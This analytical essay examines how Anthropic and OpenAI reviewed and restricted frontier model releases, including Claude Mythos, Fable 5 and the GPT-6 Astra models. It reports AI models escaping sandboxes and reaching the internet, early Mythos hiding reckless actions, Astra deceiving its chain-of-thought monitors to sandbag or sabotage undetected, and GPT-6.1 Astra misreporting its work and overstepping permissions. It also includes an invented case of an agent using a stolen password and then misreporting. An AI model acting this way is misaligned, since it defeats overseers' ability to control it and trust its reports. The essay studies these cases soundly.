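According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. Staff got the first version on 24 February.

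Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, was among the first to try Claude Mythos. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg article in which Carlini tests the model on his laptop while in Bali for a wedding and is staggered by it.

The public learned of Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. One was a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give defenders early access. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

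Anthropic carried out that plan in April under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free usage. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

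### The stated reason and the written policy

Anthropic attributes the decision to restrict the release "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview had found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their developers didn't know about, and had written working attacks that used them. Anthropic argued that the same skills would help attackers if anyone could use the model.

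In one test in the system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of Firefox crashes found by Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Opus 4.6 had turned the crashes it found into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to use them to break into the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, with some of the browser's defences removed. It succeeded far more often than the older models. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic took those two flaws out of the test.

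The word "largely" allows for other reasons. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic judged the resulting risk very low, though higher than for any earlier model, and did not give it as a reason for withholding the model.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision to restrict the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The system card's section on that policy covers chemical and biological weapons and the risks of AI acting or doing research autonomously. A separate section covers cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy did require Anthropic to publish an analysis of how the new model changed its last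 Risk Report.

The decision to withhold the model was therefore a judgement, and Anthropic doesn't name who made it. In its account of the release decision, the company writes only "we decided". The Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model affects the company's risk assessment, but who may use the model is a separate decision. Because no rule had imposed the restriction, none set the conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

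### The British institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, provided an outside check in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also tested whether the model could carry out a simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. In May, a newer version of the model completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos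 cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

AISI designed and ran these tests itself, so they independently support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance. Anthropic's system card describes very similar results from unnamed outside testers, including a completed attack on a corporate network and a failed attack on an industrial one. Those testers were probably from AISI, so the two reports should not count as separate confirmations. The unnamed testers also found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs.

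AISI's tests don't cover Anthropic's most alarming claim, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. The companies and volunteers who maintain that software are best placed to confirm the claim.

### The public version in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with them in place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

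Fable 5's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In its launch post, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. The June launch followed a plan Anthropic had published in April to block dangerous cybersecurity requests in any widely released model of this strength.

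Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, tested for more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. But AISI had made progress towards one during a brief testing period. Anthropic disclosed this and launched anyway, arguing that nobody can rule out such methods completely and that it could make them slow and costly enough to catch.

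AISI's partial result might have justified more time for testing. Anthropic wrote that its priority was "to safely release Fable as soon as we could", and that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to do so. The safety work changed the product, since Fable 5 routes most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. There is less evidence that AISI's finding affected the release date.

### The government order against Fable 5

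Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

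The US government ordered the suspension over Anthropic's objection; it did not result from an internal review. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, called the order a misunderstanding, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It added that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

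Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. The government acted after learning of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix it, and said this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If so, the method gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the result. The Amazon report would show whether the comparison was fair.

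Politics may also have contributed to the officials' decision to issue the order. Willison (2026) linked to an Axios article that attributed the order to "personality clashes," citing unnamed sources familiar with the administration's thinking and others close to Anthropic. He called it the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" he had seen on the subject.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, so McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days.

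The suspension came about because outside researchers found a fault and a government forced Anthropic to respond. Anthropic had already finished its review and launched the model, so this is not a case of a developer's review changing a launch. It also doesn't show that the review was careless, since the company had said at launch that people would find narrow ways around the safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much one such workaround mattered.

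### Cost, publicity and partnerships

The best alternative explanation for the April restriction is the cost of running the model. According to the leaked draft quoted in Neas's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic had to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, which summarises a Business Insider article, lists the cost of running such a large model among the competing theories about the delay. Anthropic didn't respond to Business Insider's request for comment on the article.

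The prices fit this theory. Glasswing partners paid $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for the text they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million for its answers. In June Anthropic charged 60% less for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at $10 and $50. Prices fell during the same two months in which Anthropic built its new safeguards, so either change could explain why the public got access in June.

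Cost doesn't explain the rest of Anthropic's behaviour well. A company that is merely short of computers can raise its price or start a waiting list. It doesn't need to choose customers who maintain important software and limit them to defensive work. Mythos 5 also runs on the same model as Fable 5 and sells at the same price, so cost can't be why Anthropic continued to restrict it after June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that this later version is also available only to vetted organisations.

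Anthropic probably had two reasons not to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the model's hacking results and its cost, and either would have been enough. Without the hacking results, the public would probably still have had to wait for a cheaper version, but Anthropic would have had little reason to reserve the model for defenders or to put such strict safeguards on Fable 5.

Other critics suspected a publicity campaign. *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quoted Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to "purposely vague language that obscures evidence" and asked whether Anthropic was seeking investment without scrutiny. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later it "tacked some guardrails on" and sold it. *Anthropic's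 Safety Superpower*, published in the business newsletter Stratechery, was sympathetic to people who see such warnings as marketing.

Khlaaf's complaint about evidence is less persuasive now that AISI has published its results, though it still applies to the thousands of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 contains an answer to Marcus. The company said it had stated in April that it hoped to release models this strong to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and that it had since built those safeguards. This is consistent with its decision in April to withhold a model that lacked them. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but that doesn't show that it exaggerated the danger. But if the model was too expensive to sell widely, withholding it cost Anthropic little in lost sales, so the restriction is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks.

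Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes another sceptical argument, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the more frightening predictions. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's decision on 7 April, when the company knew what its model could do and had not yet built safeguards for the public. If competitors were close behind, though, the restriction gave defenders only a short head start.

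Some independent commentators thought the decision was right. Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. He also wrote that OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model that a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely. Willison (2026) wrote that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me".

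Commercial partnerships probably had more influence on who got access than on the decision to exclude the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. The files Nolan saw also included plans for a retreat at an English country house, where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude features. Anthropic evidently used early access to attract big customers. But it also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which are unlikely to become big customers.

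### Evidence about the internal discussion

Almost everything known about how Anthropic reached its decision comes from Anthropic. The leaked draft is the closest thing to an internal document, but it was meant for publication, so it doesn't record what executives said to one another. It does show that at least 12 days before the announcement, the company was worried about hacking and planned to release the model to defenders first, so it didn't invent that reason at the last minute.

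Carlini is a named source with first-hand knowledge of the tests, so his account helps establish that there was a finding in February. But he works for Anthropic, and the published opening of the article doesn't describe the decision. Bloomberg's podcast episode *An AI So Powerful Anthropic Kept It From the Public* (2026) draws on the same reporting. Its description also mentions a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users were getting into Mythos, which suggests that the restriction was less secure than Anthropic intended.

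Anthropic also published a partly redacted risk report on Mythos Preview. The company let an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and other technical staff read the full text and promised to show it to some outside reviewers. The report concerns the risk that the model might sabotage the organisation using it, so even the full text might not explain why Anthropic withheld the model from the public.

No emails, minutes or sworn testimony have emerged showing that Anthropic gave up a planned public launch, or that anyone at the company argued for one. Outsiders can confirm that Mythos Preview was very good at hacking and that Anthropic restricted it, but they have to take the company's word that it restricted the model for that reason. A launch plan written before 24 February, with a forecast of how many customers Anthropic's computers could serve, would show whether the company had ever planned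 a public launch.

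## OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra and cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company had slowed work on the model for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and trained the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. That model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests.

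OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and cited its own safety tests as the reason, which no developer had done in the earlier cases. The evidence that a review changed a launch is therefore stronger than usual, but nearly all of it comes from OpenAI, and the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

### The weeks before Astra's launch

In July, OpenAI models, not including Astra, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet until it set up a more secure way to do so. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, which delayed some of Astra's training.

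Astra's test results arrived in early August. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on the model's access to networks and tools.

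On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that many jobs involving Astra were still paused and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. The longest of these pauses therefore probably did little to delay the version released on 3 September.

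OpenAI announced the Critical rating in the same post, on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

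Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI ran or commissioned all this testing, but the results closely match its definition of Critical, and the rating required more work before it could sell the model.

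### What customers received

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a staged release. A limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it over the following days. OpenAI planned to restrict the model's hacking abilities for longer. It gave those abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

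OpenAI used several layers of protection in the public version of Astra. In tests with jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers to catch requests that got past the model's training. It also monitored Astra's tool use for actions the user hadn't authorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

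The review also covered what Astra might do without a malicious user. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added "honeypots", tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The launch announcement also gives zero for Astra but 48% for Sol, perhaps because OpenAI counted something slightly different.

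In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. This made monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI cited for the launch, less reliable. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

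AISI, the British institute that had tested Claude Mythos, also reached a less favourable result than OpenAI's honeypot test. In simulations, it found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software that a target depends on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests put the model in different situations, so both results could be right, but AISI's finding is a reason to qualify OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, has sections on tests by AISI and Apollo Research, so at least some outside testing was finished in time to affect the decision.

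The review clearly altered and restricted Astra's launch, but the length of the delay is harder to establish. OpenAI says it "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" without saying when it would otherwise have launched the model. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, and some of those days would have gone into ordinary preparation.

OpenAI would probably have limited the hacking abilities in some way even without the Critical rating, which seems to have made an existing practice stricter. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and it already had a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated only High. On 5 November it released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access to follow over several weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

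### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

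A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard".

OpenAI says it met the release requirement, which it judges for itself. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended.

The halt is more contentious because on 7 August OpenAI stopped only the Astra development that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had specified what the framework asked for, since it had concluded only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level and had announced stricter controls at the same time. A stricter reader could reply that the framework also demands extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" that level, and that on 18 August OpenAI was still describing requirements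 it had "defined and started implementing".

That disagreement is difficult to resolve because the framework doesn't define a Critical standard. Its appendix describes safeguards only for the High level. In the main text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, which would presumably have supplied the missing standard. On 18 August it was still promising such an update. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, the words "Preparedness Framework" in its post linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the April 2025 version, so it had apparently not published a newer one. OpenAI did revise its Model Spec on 29 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but that document sets no conditions for releasing models.

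OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied on the framework's exception concerning competitors either. It would have had to announce that it was doing so, and its posts on Astra contain no such announcement.

OpenAI most likely released Astra under the written rule of April 2025 and filled the gap in that rule with requirements it drew up in August. There is no sign that it broke the rule on release. But it wrote the standard for its first Critical model while developing that model, then judged for itself that it had met the standard. If OpenAI had published an update beforehand, outsiders could have compared the safeguards with it.

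### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had intended to launch the model within days or weeks, according to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article from Reporter.gr that closely follows the Journal's. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

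Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at keeping to what it had permission to do, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with work without asking, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

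In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

An invented example shows how the same improvement could cause both faults. A user asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent can't open one of the files. A model that gives up easily would stop there, while a well-behaved one would ask for access. A model trained hard to finish its tasks might find a colleague's password in another folder, use it to open the file, and then tell the user that the update went normally. The user gets the finished report and has no reason to complain, so ordinary measures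 of customer satisfaction might miss the problem.

This is good evidence that a finding changed a decision. The day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, Jain, who ran the part of the company responsible, admitted on the record that an OpenAI product had misled people in tests. But all the articles about the cancellation rely on Jain or other OpenAI representatives. CNBC also confirmed the decision, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and it quoted the same statement. No outside tester is known to have examined the model, and nobody inside the company has publicly described any argument over it.

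Jain gave no scores, so it isn't clear how poorly aligned GPT-6.1 Astra was. OpenAI had just called GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model, so a successor could fall short of it and still behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had sold to the public. OpenAI may now be applying a demanding rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the last, or it may have had an easier decision because GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than everything it already sold.

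It is also unclear which rule the model failed. The Preparedness Framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour and counts lying to users as evidence against such a model, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have failed on those grounds. But Jain spoke only of an "extremely high bar", and OpenAI may instead have cancelled the release because it didn't want to sell an agent that its customers couldn't trust.

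### GPT-6.2 Astra and the fate of the cancelled model

OpenAI may not have discarded GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling its release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the company would not say whether it planned to keep testing the model internally. According to the Greek article, OpenAI planned to focus on making its future, more capable models safer.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, announcing it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra. The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". That makes the cancellation sound more like a delay. OpenAI may have kept training the same underlying model and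 sold the result under a new number, but this is only a guess from the timing.

ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI tightened its limits on risky hacking requests for the new models, and that GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI had evidently already sold a smaller 6.1 model, so its September decision applied only to the Astra version.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning it could help the company's researchers about as much as a capable mid-career engineer. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to protect a model with this rating against theft but requires no further safeguards before release, so the rating alone would not have prevented the launch. To show that the cancellation made customers safer, OpenAI would need to publish the scores of GPT-6.1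 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of honesty and scope.

### The incidents, the politics and the money

According to Axios, OpenAI said in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. This is at least partly true for GPT-6 Astra, because a model that might be Critical would have required stronger safeguards anyway. The two-week training pause, however, was mostly a response to the break-in, since OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in order to harden our training infrastructure".

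The summer's incidents influenced the GPT-6.1 decision less directly. They gave OpenAI a new honeypot test and a reason to demand more evidence of alignment, and GPT-6.1 Astra then failed to meet the higher standard. OpenAI had released Sol before a statistic on its tendency to go after forbidden targets was published. GPT-6.1 Astra might well have passed the review that Sol passed. Its own review stopped the release, probably because the incidents had made the process stricter.

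On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet from a system that should have been offline. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September, three days before news of the cancellation. The company said, according to Mint, that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident can't have been the evidence for cancelling that release. It could still have made executives less willing to release another model that tended to exceed its permissions.

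No government is known to have ordered or requested the cancellation. President Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, and the administration's process for reviewing models before release was voluntary, according to RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, backed a law to pause AI development. Sam Altman had put more pressure on himself earlier in September by endorsing a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down. Releasing a more deceptive model a few weeks later would have been awkward. The announcement also came the day before Trump was due to meet AI executives. These circumstances could explain why OpenAI talked so openly about its decision, but they explain the decision itself less well.

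OpenAI's plans to raise money could have been a reason either to release GPT-6.1 Astra or to cancel it. ITPro describes the company as preparing for a public listing. In 2024, according to Fortune's sources, Altman had hurried o1 into a product largely to impress investors, and a stronger Astra in October might have served the same purpose. But after a summer of break-ins, investors may have feared another accident more than a missing upgrade. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling, since it had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said that more would follow soon. There is no direct evidence that money influenced the decision.

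The most useful evidence would be a dated record of the tests' pass marks. If OpenAI had recorded the honesty score it required before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, and the model then fell short, there would be little reason to attribute the cancellation to politics or money.

### Stopping a release, stopping training and stopping internal use

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's customers from a model that might exceed its permissions in their accounts, and kept a new tool away from criminals. It did not address the kind of accident that had alarmed people that summer, because those incidents, as ITPro points out, mostly happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

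Training agents carries its own risks. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, often with tools and the ability to run code, before anyone knows how well it will behave. A pause prevents a partly trained model from causing harm and gives engineers time to build better barriers before the next model becomes more capable. In November, OpenAI wrote that, given the current state of the field, frontier models should train without a live internet connection.

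Between a model's training and release, employees use it as an agent for real work, which may involve the company's code and computer systems. A misaligned model could damage these or weaken the safeguards on its successors. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. Cancelling a public release doesn't remove this risk, and could prolong it if the company keeps using the model internally. Outsiders may also learn less about an unreleased model, because OpenAI promises in its framework to publish results for "major deployments", and a model that never reaches customers may not count as one.

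After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. Under its August rules, staff who are alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September the alert came after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI let the run continue for much longer than its rules allow.

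This pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public within four days of each other, but OpenAI could have done either without the other. The cancellation protected customers from the model, while the pause in training guarded against another agent getting out of the laboratory.

Pausing everything also stops safety research, because researchers need to run the models. In August OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so that this work could resume before the rest.

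### Critics on both sides

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI set the release criteria, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, and a company with lower standards or less money could have launched after the same results. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, made the broader charge that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

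RedState draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It presents the cancellation as evidence that companies can restrain themselves, and warns that American rules would not bind Chinese developers. It concedes that there are "obvious questions" about a company that misjudges a model or has a lower standard. One cancellation isn't enough to resolve those questions, because it shows only what OpenAI did once, while the public was watching it closely.

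The best-known sceptics opposed a slowdown of the whole industry. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed predictions of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and Trump called such worries a "hoax". The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the warnings were "becoming a panic" and that companies should manage any safety risks themselves. OpenAI did that when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation is consistent with Sacks's position.

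OpenAI partly accepts a more practical objection to the limits on GPT-6 Astra. It expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people who defend computer systems, who had much to gain from the model's full abilities. By November, OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. While only a few testers had such a tool, other defenders couldn't use it to search their own software. But an attacker with the tool could have found the same flaws before anyone had repaired them, which helps explain the restriction.

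## How accounts of internal reviews become public

A newspaper reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Most earlier cases took much longer to become public. The accusation about Microsoft's test in India came out roughly a year and a half after the test, and Altman's alleged claim about three GPT-4 features came out after more than two years. How soon people hear about a review, and which parts of it, depends on who has a reason to talk and what they would risk by talking.

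### What each route shows and leaves out

System cards are the most regular source, because developers publish them with most major launches. They cover test results and safeguards well but disagreement poorly. OpenAI did publish its forecasters' prediction that delaying GPT-4 would reduce the risk of a race, but system cards seldom record that a tester objected or that the company postponed the launch.

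A company's account of its own failure can explain a decision better than a system card does. OpenAI's second post on the sycophantic ChatGPT update is the best example. But OpenAI wrote it after users had complained in public, and a company has little incentive to describe a bad decision that nobody outside it has noticed.

Anonymous leaks tend to reveal details that companies leave out, such as the deadline, disagreements over it, and who asked for more time. They rarely include the test data, perhaps because copying a report is riskier than describing it.

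Former employees who speak under their own names usually describe a pattern rather than a particular launch. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", but he didn't identify a launch. He was more specific about security, saying that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4.

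Official inquiries can demand records, but they often produce general statements. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, prepared for a hearing, Toner (2024) said that in some companies launch dates dictate how much safety work "can be crammed in beforehand". She didn't mention a false report about the Deployment Safety Board that she had caught herself. In a letter to Altman of 1 August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) described the rushed tests of GPT-4o, then asked three questions about employment agreements, employees' requests to talk to federal authorities, and investigations by the financial regulator. He didn't ask for the GPT-4o test records.

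Lawsuits can bring out private messages and testimony that nobody would have volunteered, but lawyers ask the questions that help their side. In *Musk v. Altman*, they focused on whether Altman had been honest about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), and the reported testimony never established whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

Book writers have time to reconstruct a meeting from several people's memories, as Keach Hagey apparently did for OpenAI's board, but they tend to be more interested in character and power than in test results. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Dario and Daniela Amodei describe Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Their description helps explain why people left OpenAI but does not include any red team's findings.

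### Why OpenAI's insiders kept quiet

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing critical. That month the news site Vox reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

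Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, the threat would still have silenced people who believed it.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and promised to drop the wording from future exit papers. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress caused to "great people who have worked hard for us".

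OpenAI's release covered only non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism. It didn't cover non-disclosure clauses, which forbid revealing confidential information, so it didn't free anyone to publish a test report. A former employee could now call the company reckless but might still break a contract by explaining which test had prompted the remark. This may be one reason named insiders so often speak in general terms.

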